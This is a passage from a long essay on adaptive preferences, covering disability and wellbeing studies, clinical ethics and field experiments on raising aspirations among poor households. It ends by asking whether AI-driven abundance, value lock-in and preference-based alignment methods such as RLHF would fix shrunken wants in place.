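This division is more useful than the one in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), where Barnes proposed trusting preferences that come from facts about who we are, such as our sex or a disability, and distrusting those that come from social wrongs. But pain is a fact about a person's body, and it can limit what that person can do as much as a physical barrier does. Barnes has more recently written that it seems wrong to call poor health just as good as vibrant health, and that applying Barnes's own sort of view to differences in health would hide how much health matters.

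Begon also points out that if we never diagnose adaptation, officials can ignore mistreatment that nobody complains about. It helps to ask exactly what a person is content with. A wheelchair user may be content with her body and also with never going to the library. We can trust her judgment about her body and still build a ramp at the library.

### Life satisfaction before and after

Someone who loses her hearing at forty can compare being deaf with hearing, which Anita can't do. Marsh suggests that evidence about many such people could support claims that no one person's experience can. Several researchers have looked for this evidence in yearly surveys, like the one behind the German poverty results, that include some people both before and after they become disabled.

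Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used a German and a British survey to track people's wellbeing before and after they became disabled. The German survey covered 679 such people for about seven years before and seven years after, and the British one covered 272 for about three and a half years before and five after. Their wellbeing fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with larger drops among the more severely disabled. If a standard deviation is 2 points on a ten-point scale, they fell by between 0.8 and 2.5 points. Lucas found little recovery afterwards.

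Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also used the British survey but found considerably more adaptation. They estimated that people eventually recovered about 50% of the initial loss in life satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

The two studies disagree about how much people recover. They share some of their data, so the disagreement presumably comes largely from how they defined disability and modelled recovery. Neither found that people usually recover fully.

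These results can be compatible with Albrecht and Devlieger's, since a woman whose satisfaction falls from 8 to 7 may still tell an interviewer that her life is good. The interviews also included whoever was disabled at the time, while the panel studies were about people who *became* disabled. People who became disabled had to give up plans and habits that someone born deaf never had, so their answers are little evidence about Anita.

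The results don't settle the argument over mere difference either. People who become disabled often lose their jobs, some of their income and easy access to other people's houses. Barnes would expect their satisfaction to fall in a society like ours, and so would somebody who holds a bad-difference view. To tell the two views apart, we would need a society that treated disabled people fairly.

The panel studies weaken the idea that adaptation has numbed disabled people in general. If people automatically became content with whatever happened to them, the losses in reported wellbeing should have disappeared, but they mostly didn't. Since disabled people evidently can report that their lives have got worse, we have more reason to believe those who say their lives are going well.

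### What patients would give up

A satisfaction score can't show whether a person would like to be cured. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted them to record their moods for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, but a patient in a good mood can still be waiting anxiously for a transplant.

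Health researchers measure how much patients want a cure with the *time trade-off*. They ask a patient to choose between, say, ten more years with her condition and a shorter life without it, and vary the shorter life until she can't decide. If she is torn between ten years as she is and eight years cured, she would give up two years in ten, and the researchers score her condition like this:

8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

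A patient who had stopped wanting a cure would give up nothing and score 1. The score measures wants more closely than a satisfaction survey does, but it also reflects her fear of dying.

In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues put such questions to people with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag), people who had once had one, and members of the public. Current patients rated the condition higher than former patients did, so they would have given up less of their lives to be rid of it, though on average they would still have given up some.

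Former patients have lived both with and without a bag, so their judgment may be the better guide. If it is, current patients have adapted and no longer see how much better life could be. But former patients have also adapted, to life without a bag, and they may remember the bag as worse than it was. Elster's farm labourer raises the same difficulty. People who have lived both lives are better placed to compare them, but they still have to judge from the one they are living now.

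The two kinds of question can also get conflicting answers in the most severe conditions. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by moving their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with the condition. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their wellbeing, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Yet, as Marsh reports, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

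Marsh treats that figure as a sign that disabled people's testimony is mixed, and it might be. But someone can enjoy her life and still not want a medical team to fight to prolong it, as many healthy eighty-year-olds would agree. Only about half the people invited took part, and those who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply.

If cheerful dialysis patients still want working kidneys, a desire theorist can easily explain what is missing from their lives. The hard cases are people like Anita, who say they wouldn't take a cure, because we can't determine from mood or trade-offs who is right about them.

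### Adaptive preferences in the clinic

In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) notes that writers on both sides make sweeping claims. Some mainstream bioethicists think disabled people overrate their lives, and some disability bioethicists also argue that adaptation distorts disabled people's view of themselves. He argues that the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing, would both rule out such blanket claims, so we have to look at the particular person.

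*First among equals?* (2022), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that medicine needs a concept of autonomy that clinicians can use in real situations, and that this makes it difficult to treat the worrying adaptive preferences as straightforwardly nonautonomous. Although a doctor can check whether a patient understands the treatment, she can't very well check whether any past injustice has shaped his standards.

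In *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026), published in the same journal, Shadi Heidarifar argues that doctors and ethicists spend too much effort judging preferences one at a time. They either override a suspect preference to benefit the patient or accept it because it makes sense to the patient. She wants them to ask first how the patient came to live in a world where that preference made sense. She examines both the norms and material conditions around the patient and how the patient has interpreted and coped with them.

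Her summary for clinicians, Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, comes down to three questions:

- How did this preference come to make sense in the patient's circumstances?
- Are there meaningful alternatives that the patient could realistically choose?
- If not, what would have to change for other options to become livable?

Suppose Tomas, who is thirty and recently paralysed, asks his doctors to turn off his ventilator. One doctor thinks his wish is a symptom of despair and wants to refuse, while another thinks it is his decision. Using Heidarifar's questions, they would ask what he expects his life to be like, and he might say that the only place available to him is a nursing home two hours from his friends. They could then find out whether he could live at home with paid carers. If he could, and still wanted to die, they would know much more about what he wants.

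Heidarifar accepts that her questions won't always lead to one answer. If nobody will pay for the carers, the doctors can't use them to work out what to do tonight. Tomas's preference may then be both adaptive and the best one available to him, and the doctors still have to decide whether to act on it. Most people would say that a competent patient can refuse a ventilator. But whatever the doctors decide about Tomas, the nursing home would still be a reason to change what the next patient is offered.

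## What happens to aspirations when limits are lifted

Suppose a free nursing college opens near Anna's farm when she is forty. She stopped wanting to be a nurse because she couldn't become one, so she may start wanting it again, or she may have been a farmer for too long. If people usually regain the wants they gave up once they have more options, the council can open the college and wait. Otherwise, the college will mostly help her daughters.

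Three changes could widen Anna's options, and one can happen without the others. She could get more resources, such as money for the fees. She could see a new example of what is possible, such as a neighbour her own age who trains as a nurse. Or she could get practice in pursuing goals, perhaps from a teacher who helps her apply and work out who will do the milking. Researchers have tried versions of all three in poor communities and measured people's *aspirations*, the future conditions they want and treat as goals.

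### The capacity to aspire

In *The Capacity to Aspire* (2004), the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai treats aspiring as a capacity that people get from their culture, which contains ideas about the future as well as the past. He compares this capacity to being able to read a map. Some people have much more of it than others, and he thinks that poor people often lack practice at aspiring. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026), in *The Future in Mind*, quote him as saying that privileged people have explored the future "more frequently and realistically", while poorer people have "a more brittle horizon of aspirations".

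A doctor's daughter who wants to be a nurse has probably watched cousins apply to colleges. She knows which exams matter and whom to ask about a grant, and some of her smaller plans have already failed without ruining her. At sixteen Anna wanted to be a nurse just as much, but she knew only that there was a college and that it cost too much. When she couldn't pay, she had no other way to become one.

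If Appadurai is right, opening a free college may not be enough to make nursing a goal for Anna again. She may also need to see how someone from a farm becomes a nurse, and to try a few of the steps herself.

### Goals that are neither too near nor too far

In *Aspirations and Inequality* (2017), the economists Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray model a society in which people's aspirations depend on what they see others earning. Those aspirations affect how much people invest, which in turn affects what everyone earns. In a later review, *Aspirations and Economic Behavior* (2020), they add that aspirations can inspire people, but that even higher ones can leave them frustrated and resentful.

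A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a farmer can raise her income by some amount *g*. The increase is worth *g* to her, but the saving and extra work it takes reduce that benefit by *g*² ÷ 20. With no particular goal, she does best to raise her income by 10, which leaves her 10 − 5 = 5 better off. Now suppose she aspires to earn as much as her neighbours, and catching up would be worth an extra 10 to her.

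| How much more the neighbours earn | Her net gain from catching up | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | She overtakes them anyway | Raises her income by 10, as before |
| 20 | 20 − 20 + 10 = 10 | Raises her income by 20 |
| 30 | 30 − 45 + 10 = −5 | Gives up on catching them and raises her income by 10 |

The goal makes a difference only in the middle row. She will make an extra effort to close a gap of up to about 24. Genicot and Ray find that a society of such people can settle into separate clusters of richer and poorer households.

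The table doesn't show what happens to the farmer's want in the last row. She may keep wanting to earn what her neighbours earn and feel frustrated, or she may stop wanting it, as the fox did. So a neighbour's success could raise her aspirations or, after a while, lower them again.

### More resources

Between 2007 and 2010 the Latin American charity TECHO built wooden houses for families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Each house measured six metres by three and had no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It cost less than $1,000, of which the family paid a tenth. A lottery decided which families in each slum could have one. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), in *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, followed 2,373 households in 74 of these slums.

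Before the lottery, four-fifths of the rooms had walls of poor material such as plastic or cardboard, yet only 13% of households said they aspired to improve their homes. Taken at face value, that is a striking example of shrunken wants. But over 85% of the families who won the lottery took a house, and the others couldn't afford their tenth of the cost. Almost everyone wanted a better house once somebody made a real offer. (These families had agreed to enter the lottery, so any who truly preferred their old walls may have stayed out of it.)

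This fits Baber's view that poor people readily take better options when they believe in them. The families had lived in the slum for an average of twelve years, on about $55 a month per person. They may not have thought of a new house as a goal, because they couldn't afford one. If so, a question about aspirations will miss many things people would gladly accept.

The new houses made people happier, but much of the effect wore off. TECHO built in two phases, so when the interviewers returned, some winners had been in their new houses for about 16 months and others for about 24. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) reports that after 16 months the winners were about 20 percentage points more likely than the losers to be satisfied with their quality of life. After 24 months the difference was about 8 points. The winners' gain in satisfaction with their floors,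 walls and roofs also shrank by about half, but they remained more satisfied than the losers.

A growing desire for better housing does not seem to explain why the winners' satisfaction fell back. About 16% of winners in urban slums now wanted to improve their housing within the slum, compared with 13% who had wanted home improvements before, and the figure was no higher among those who had had their houses longer. A desire theorist could say that the winners kept most of what they had gained, even though they enjoyed it less. They may also have begun to want other things, such as a fridge, which the housing question would not have covered.

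Cash is a better test of whether wants grow, because people can use it for their own goals. Orkin, Garlick and colleagues (2025), in *Aspiring to a better future*, ran an experiment with 8,300 poor women in 415 Kenyan villages. In some villages, the charity GiveDirectly offered poor households $2,237 (adjusted for local prices) with no conditions attached, about 60% of what a household consumed in a year. The researchers asked the women what income and assets they would like their household to have in ten years, and how much education they would like one of their children to get.

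Seventeen months later, women in the cash villages had substantially higher aspirations. *Aspiring to a Better Future* (Orkin, Garlick and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that the gap between what women had and what they aspired to grew almost as much as the aspirations themselves, so the women were not just adding the usual amount to a starting point the money had improved.

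This is good evidence that resources can expand people's wants even when nobody coaches them to aim higher. But GiveDirectly offered the cash to poor households throughout a village, so a woman who got it could also watch her neighbours use theirs, and the study can't fully separate the two influences. Programmes that attach conditions to their payments have also raised aspirations, but those results are even harder to interpret. Orkin and colleagues point out that the conditions often bring families into contact with teachers and health workers, who may have changed what people want.

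### When only the neighbours gain

The families who lost the housing lottery got no new resources, but they could see the new houses every day. After 16 months, losers in urban slums were 56% more likely than winners to want to improve their housing within the slum (roughly 25% against 16%). In the slums with 24 months of exposure, that difference had largely disappeared. The losers hadn't spent more on their houses in the meantime, so having made the improvements can't explain why they stopped wanting them.

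Money seems to have affected how long the wants lasted. Galiani and colleagues divided the urban households into a richer half and a poorer half:

| Urban households | Losers' lead over winners after 16 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Richer half | 11 percentage points | 3 |
| Poorer half | 6 percentage points | −9 |

The poorer losers ended up less likely than the winners to want better housing where they lived. The researchers suggest in VoxDev (2018) that people who can't afford their aspirations lower them to reduce their frustration. This resembles Elster's account of the fox, except that here people had to develop the want before they could lose it.

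In the rural slums, families who did not get a new house never showed higher aspirations. Rural families were poorer than urban ones and had worse houses to begin with, so the same new house put their neighbours further ahead. The researchers think these families saw the gap as too wide to close, as in the last row of the farmer's table. That is plausible, but urban and rural areas differ in many other ways, and city life may itself encourage people to believe they can improve their homes.

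The study also included no slums where nobody got a house, so it can't show what the losers would have wanted if nobody had won one. The families with 16 and 24 months of exposure lived in different slums, although the two groups looked alike at the start. The losers were 23% less likely than the winners to want a better house outside the slum, while both groups were about equally likely to want to stay as they were. The new houses may therefore have changed where the losers wanted better housing more than whether they wanted it.

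Galiani and colleagues' conclusion partly conflicts with Appadurai's. They think very poor people may be able to aspire to more but unable to sustain those aspirations without the means to act on them. The losers never differed from the winners in what they *expected* to happen over the next five years, even while the losers wanted more. But the researchers doubt that low expectations explain the decline in aspirations, because aspirations also faded among people who expected to get what they wanted.

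### New examples

People who see a neighbour win a free house in a lottery learn that a better house is pleasant to have, but not how to get one by other means. In 2010, Bernard and colleagues tested a different sort of example by showing films to farmers in Doba, a remote and very poor district of Ethiopia. The four fifteen-minute documentaries were about people from similar villages who had escaped poverty largely through their own efforts. One woman had built up a flour-trading business, and one man had spent three years saving for a water pump.

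The sample was 1,152 households in 64 villages. About a third of the households in each village, chosen at random, got tickets to the documentaries. Another group got tickets to an Ethiopian comedy show, to check whether an outing and a big screen alone could change people, and the rest only answered the surveys. Interviewers asked the head of each household and any spouse what income and assets they would like to achieve and how much schooling they would like their eldest child to get.

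Their wants before the films were not especially small. The typical respondent aspired to roughly twice their current income and assets. The poorest third wanted almost 14 years of schooling for their eldest child, only half a year less than the richest third, although the women in the sample averaged about one year of schooling and the men about three. Poorer people did aspire to less income and wealth than their richer neighbours, but poverty seems to have limited these parents' aspirations for schooling much less than their ability to achieve them.

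Five years later, the people who had seen the documentaries had aspirations 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The comedy audience showed no such change. The effects straight after the films and at six months were smaller and less certain, though the researchers can't rule out that the effect was the same size throughout. In one of their alternative analyses, the five-year difference between the documentary viewers and the households that saw nothing was no longer statistically significant.

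The effects on behaviour are easier to see. Adults in the documentary group worked nearly half an hour more a day, and their households spent 36% more on schooling than those that saw no film. Among children who were 11 to 15 when their parents saw the films, about twice as many had finished primary school. These effects are surprisingly large for an hour of film, but people probably remembered the screening, since no household in the sample owned a television and most people watched one about once a year, if at all. Bernard and colleagues are cautious about expecting the same results elsewhere.

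The films may also have worked partly by increasing people's resources. After five years, the documentary group owned more tools and household goods and had better houses. Perhaps the films persuaded people to work a little harder, and they began to aspire to more after becoming a little richer. Bernard and colleagues think something like this may have happened, with the films' example helping people to start trying things out, and people raising their goals as they saw results.

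The gap between what they had and what they wanted also widened. If we judged their lives by the share of their wants they had satisfied, the films might have made them worse off. Yet on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best, they placed themselves about a fifth of a step higher than the group that saw nothing. Their ratings were not clearly higher than the comedy audience's, and they rated themselves no happier than the other groups. Still, there was no sign that wanting more had made them miserable.

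The effect of a real-life example is harder to separate from other changes. Lori Beaman and colleagues studied women leaders in Indian villages, and Orkin and colleagues group this work with studies in which people invested more in education, or did better at it, after seeing successful people like themselves. But earlier research by Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found that women leaders also changed which public goods their villages got. A girl in such a village who starts to want more schooling may be copying the leader or responding to changes in the village.

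### Practice in pursuing goals

The Kenyan experiment also included an 80-minute workshop. Women watched a video about two fictional local women who set higher goals and planned for obstacles, then practised doing the same themselves. In other villages, women attended a placebo workshop with the same pictures and facts about ways to earn money, but without the life stories or the planning. This comparison matters because someone who learns that chickens are profitable may start to want chickens without becoming more ambitious.

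Over the next 17 months, the workshop without any cash raised women's aspirations and increased their households' spending on tools, stock and other inputs by 22%, their revenue by 11% and their consumption by 4%. The researchers found almost no effect on other psychological measures, such as patience or belief in one's own abilities. Appadurai seems to be right that practice can help, but the workshop combined practice with new examples, so we can't tell which mattered more.

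The researchers also tried the workshop and the cash together. If poor women needed practice before they could turn money into new goals, the combination should have worked better than cash alone. It worked about equally well for both aspirations and investment, apparently because the cash had already done whatever the workshop would have done. This counts against the idea that a weak capacity to aspire survives a sudden improvement in people's circumstances, at least for goals about income, assets and schooling.

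Longer courses have done worse. David McKenzie, Aakash Mohpal and Dean Yang tested one in the Philippines, which Orkin and colleagues group with two other studies of courses lasting several weeks. In these studies aspirations rose within one to three months and then fell back, and the courses had little effect on saving or investment. Many participants were clients of small-loan lenders or members of farming co-operatives. Orkin and colleagues suggest that the loans or farming support may already have raised their aspirations, leaving less room for a course to raise them further.

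The studies also measured aspirations differently. The Philippine researchers asked questions such as "What is a dream timeline?", which was a planning tool from the course. Someone could learn or forget the answer without any change in what they wanted, so some of the fading may have been people forgetting their lessons.

### Which wants come back

Resources alone seem to be enough for people to want money and the things it buys again, and some people had probably never stopped wanting them. The Kenyan women aspired to more once they had cash, and the slum families took the houses as soon as they could get them. Examples and practice can also raise such wants when nobody provides money, but only if people can act on them. The Ethiopian farmers could work longer hours and save for a pump, whereas the poorest lottery losers could do little about their walls.

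The researchers in these experiments mostly measured amounts, such as how much income or how many years of school people wanted. None of them asked about the sort of want that Anna lost, which was for a particular kind of life. She could say she wants twice her present income without ever thinking of nursing, and she would probably spend a large cash gift on cows.

More than money is probably needed for wants like hers, and especially for wants a person never formed. Luisa doesn't want an evening class that is already open to her, some of Burchardt's teenagers left school although they could have stayed, and the women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water without first becoming richer. These cases are much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but they address the question more directly.

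We also don't know whether the experiments revived old wants or created new ones. The participants were already poor when the researchers met them, and the researchers had no record of what they had wanted before. To find out whether a want lost to adaptation comes back, researchers would have to ask sixteen-year-olds what they hope for, wait until some have given up those hopes, and then offer a random half of that group what they had hoped for.

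They would also have to wait long enough for an answer. The Kenyan study followed women for 17 months, the housing study covered up to about two years, and the Ethiopian study lasted five. The housing researchers would have missed the decline if they had looked only at the slums with 16 months of exposure, and the Ethiopian researchers would have found little change in aspirations if they had stopped at six months. Anna had twenty-four years to get used to the farm, so if she doesn't apply to the college in its first year, the council shouldn't conclude that she never will.

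## Whether AI abundance would fix shrunken wants in place

Anna's council has only one college to offer, but some people who build AI expect it to lift nearly everybody's limits. In *Built for broad benefit*, written for the AI company OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki (2026) propose to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to benefit from "in whatever way they choose". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) hopes AI will help everyone achieve their goals and wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life".

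Elon Musk expects money to lose its purpose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Musk told *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots will produce more goods and services than people can consume. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits", because the technology for abundance doesn't guarantee that anyone will share the results.

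Even if the politics does permit it, helping people achieve their goals may not give them excellent lives. An assistant that asks Anna about her goals will get her a fair price for her milk and build her children houses next door, and she won't ask for much more.

### Easygoing liberalism and common-sense utopia

Some people would say this is good enough, as long as Anna is rich and free. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call this view *easygoing liberalism* in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a really good future. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Easygoing liberals think material abundance and individual freedom are basically sufficient, whatever people choose, because people can then live "the lives that they want to live".

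Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*, which should satisfy an easygoing liberal. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little.

One scale for how good a future would be gives extinction a value of 0 and the *best feasible future* a value of 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A *near-best* future, or eutopia, is worth at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future at least 0.5. These values are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Easygoing liberals hold that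 common-sense utopia is at least mostly great, so they must think it at least as good as that coin toss.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing liberalism is probably wrong. They say people could engineer their own and their children's preferences to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

Most of their case doesn't depend on this remark, however. They argue that a civilisation confined to one solar system might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a larger one could. People might also mistreat digital minds, or divide up the resources of space badly. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, in which case a very low score on one makes the whole value low. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02.

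The remark also describes a different case from Anna's. People who edit their preferences to match their circumstances are using something like the desire machine, but Anna's wish faded without anyone designing the change. Moorhouse and MacAskill even give a reason to expect wants to grow. They compare great futures to a mirage that recedes as we approach, because people who get what they thought they lacked tend to reset their expectations and find that more is missing.

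Anyone who thinks adaptation is a problem for easygoing liberalism has to argue for that separately. The worry would be that AI arrives while many people still have wants shaped by scarcity, and satisfies those wants so well that they never change.

### Three conditions for lock-in

Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes very hard to change for a long time. For shrunken wants to end up like that, three things would have to be true:

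- scarcity shrank people's wants before abundance arrived;
- AI systems satisfy those wants as they stand;
- nothing later reopens them.

The evidence that scarcity shrinks wants is stronger for education and careers than for money and health. So in a newly rich world, probably few people will have stopped wanting medicine, but many may be like Anna and Luisa.

The problem could also be much more general. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Nick Bostrom's book of that name, objects that Bostrom concentrates on satisfying the values of the people now debating utopia, and that those values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. A man of seventy may accept dying at eighty-five partly because he has never had the option of living two hundred healthy years. His preference is adaptive on the availability definition, however rich he is. If such preferences are common, the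 people who design the abundance will have them too.

Companies have good reasons to satisfy people's existing wants. Customers who get what they ask for tend to come back, and second-guessing them seems disrespectful. Altman (2025) says one app should help people who want to get fit or start a business, but if a user truly just wants to "doom scroll and be angry", "then ok, we'll help you with that". He would like people to think their time was well spent, but he doesn't want to be paternalistic about what that means.

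Still, AI could satisfy only some of what people want. Ruan (2026) expects in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that human attention, care and positional goods may stay scarce even after AGI. Positional goods, such as status, are valuable partly because other people have less of them. Anna wants her children close by, and a machine can build the houses but can't make her daughter prefer the village to the city. Wants like these will keep causing frustration, and frustrated people sometimes look for another way to live.

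AI could most easily satisfy wants for goods and services, and those are mostly the wants for which the evidence of adaptation is weakest, so the worry is less serious than it first appears. Luisa is an exception, because part of what she wants is for teachers to leave her alone, and that want is also very easy to satisfy.

The strongest reply to the worry is that abundance would remove the limits that made people adapt. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, where people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and ended much of their day at sunset. They guess that the wonder of electric light wore off quickly, but that what people chose to do with it lasted. The townspeople did not need higher aspirations before they got electricity.

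The Kenyan cash experiment supports the same conclusion, since the women aspired to more once they had money. If abundance had this effect on everyone, shrunken wants would grow again on their own.

But some limits are social or imaginative, and cheap goods don't remove them. Luisa already turns down a class she could attend, and more money wouldn't change her husband's mind or her neighbours' opinion of women who study. Household machines could free up women's time, but they couldn't open professions that excluded women. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson attributes the change in women's roles in the twentieth century to both household machines and changes in policy.

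Limits on imagination are harder still to notice. Anna may never ask her assistant about nursing, because at forty it doesn't occur to her that it's an option. Being well looked after might even make this worse, by removing the boredom or irritation that would have led her to seek alternatives. The Kenyan results count somewhat against that, but nobody has tested what happens when people can have practically anything.

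### What could keep wants from reopening

In the past, a want that one generation lost could come back in the next. Even if Anna never thinks about nursing again, her daughters might. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill explains how advanced technology could weaken this and other sources of change.

He adopts a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was really uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change over time, as when a society is locked into a cycle of booms and busts.

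Several of the mechanisms MacAskill describes could affect what people want. People who live indefinitely could keep their power, so their values might not give way to those of their children. Parents might be able to choose their children's preferences. People could also edit themselves, sometimes in ways that protect the edits from later change. MacAskill imagines someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep wanting it.

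Institutions could last much longer too. A dominant government might train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put the AGI in charge of the police and army. The government could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted from the original's goals. MacAskill thinks a government wouldn't need all this at the start, because leaders who can secure power for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

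He thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects of some kind, but he is mostly concerned with the values of whoever holds power. Nobody has much reason to build an AGI to keep Luisa preferring her stall, but her neighbours might have a reason to use one to preserve their custom that reading isn't for women. That custom would then keep shrinking the wants of girls not yet born.

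A commenter on Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that self-modification and the design of new beings would make society less stable. That seems quite possible, because if people can change their wants at will, some will try new ones. Long lives could have the same effect. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor expects that a life of millions of years would greatly change how it feels to have a purpose.

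Abundance alone probably wouldn't keep people's wants shrunken for long. The danger is greater if people use new technology to make themselves, their children or their customs resistant to change before they have found out what else they might want. A loving parent, and not only a dictator, could do this by giving a daughter a lifelong taste for the farm because it worked for Anna.

### What would be left to want

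Suppose Anna starts wanting to be a nurse again. In the world Nick Bostrom imagines in *Deep Utopia*, she may find that no hospital needs her. His website explains that in this "post-instrumental" world, nobody's effort would be necessary for any practical purpose. According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could do almost anything better than we could, including the things we do to improve ourselves. Fees and distance would no longer block Anna as they did when she was sixteen, but nursing would have lost much of what made it worth doing.

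More income might not make up for that. Stevenson reports that richer countries have higher life satisfaction, with a correlation of roughly 80% between satisfaction and the logarithm of income per person. But when Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The difference disappears once researchers account for religiosity, so religion seems to explain it. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning, so we can't count on wealth from AI to protect it.

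Bostrom doesn't forecast what people would want instead. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom's book surveys the possible answers and avoids specific predictions. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some of those answers: people might try to make the universe more interesting, honour the traditions of their elders, seek enchantment or orient themselves towards the good. They might also receive a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs them, personally, to do something.

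The gift of purpose suits Anna quite well. A dying neighbour might want Anna to sit with her at night, even if a machine could manage the pain better. Ruan expects this kind of care, among other things, to stay scarce. Giving it would satisfy some of the wish behind the career Anna wanted at sixteen, though it isn't that career, and she could do it only if someone else wanted her in particular.

People in a post-instrumental world would also have an easier way to escape dissatisfaction, because human nature would be "fully malleable", as Bostrom's website puts it. According to Calum Chace's website, people who could modify their own mental states could escape their despair at being useless. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the worst case is that anyone who couldn't think of anything else to do could live in perfect bliss forever. This may be a comfort, but it might also leave someone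 content with very little. In an afternoon, Anna could remove her regret about nursing, long before she found the neighbour.

### Three policies for Luisa

Imagine that Luisa gets an AI assistant and as much money as she can use. Her assistant could follow any of three policies.

It could *satisfy her present wants*. It would find her the best pitch at the market, take over the chores that cause arguments at home and check the wholesaler's bills. Since she has said she doesn't want lessons, it would never mention the class.

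The AI could *satisfy her wants as they change*. At first this would look the same. But if she heard her niece reading a story aloud and wondered what else was in the book, the AI would offer to teach her to read.

Or it could *widen her experience first* by inviting her to spend a month at the class and meet women who learned to read at her age. It would then help with whatever she wanted, even if that was only vegetables.

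We can score these with the strengths we gave her wants earlier: 4 for a good pitch, 3 for peace at home, 2 for avoiding the class and, if she comes to want it, 6 for learning to read. We assume she would want to read for its own sake, since the assistant can now deal with the bills.

| How we judge her life | Satisfy present wants | Satisfy wants as they change | Widen experience first |
|---|---|---|---|
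| Pleasure | Good if her days stay pleasant | Much the same, perhaps with less boredom | Better only if she enjoys what she finds |
| Total of actual wants | 9 | 9 until she wants to read, then 13 | 13 if she comes to want to read |
| Total of informed wants | 1 | 1 until she starts learning, then 13 | 13 if she learns |
| Objective list | No reading or learning | None unless something prompts her | Best if she learns |

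A hedonist has no general reason to prefer the wider life. Stevenson notes that American women's reported wellbeing declined in the late twentieth century while their social roles changed rapidly, so new possibilities don't always make people feel better. If Luisa's days at the stall are as pleasant as they could be, a hedonist should leave her there.

Someone who adds up actual wants will favour widening if it gives Luisa a strong new want that she can satisfy. Following her wants as they change might do nearly as well, but that depends on luck. If she first heard her niece twenty years into the next forty, her average score would be (20 × 9 + 20 × 13) ÷ 40 = 11. Someone who looks only at the *share* of her wants that she satisfies will see no difference between the policies, because that share is 100% under each.

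The result reverses if her husband makes trouble over the class. She satisfies her wants for the pitch and for reading but loses her peace at home, so her total is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7, less than the 9 she had before. Widening her experience without doing anything about the people who limit her could leave her worse off by her own standards.

She might also try the class and dislike it. Her score would go back to 9 after a tedious month, and a theorist who had assumed that an informed Luisa would want to read would have been wrong. An objective list theorist might still think she was missing something, but could hardly say that she didn't know what it was.

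The choice of theory would matter more in a world of advanced AI than it does today. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that theories of wellbeing now agree largely because health and wealth are useful under all of them. That agreement will break down as people get better at aiming for exactly what they value. A life designed for the most pleasure might turn into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it. A consistent hedonist might reject all three policies for Luisa and give her that bliss, while people who hold either of the other two theories would think she had lost almost everything.

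### What AI systems should aim at

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, face the choice between these policies in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the dominant approach as "preferentist" because it treats people's preferences as the target.

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare an AI system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the system to give answers that score well. The method needs some assumption about how choices reveal preferences. A common one is that people usually choose what is best for them but make random errors:

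P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

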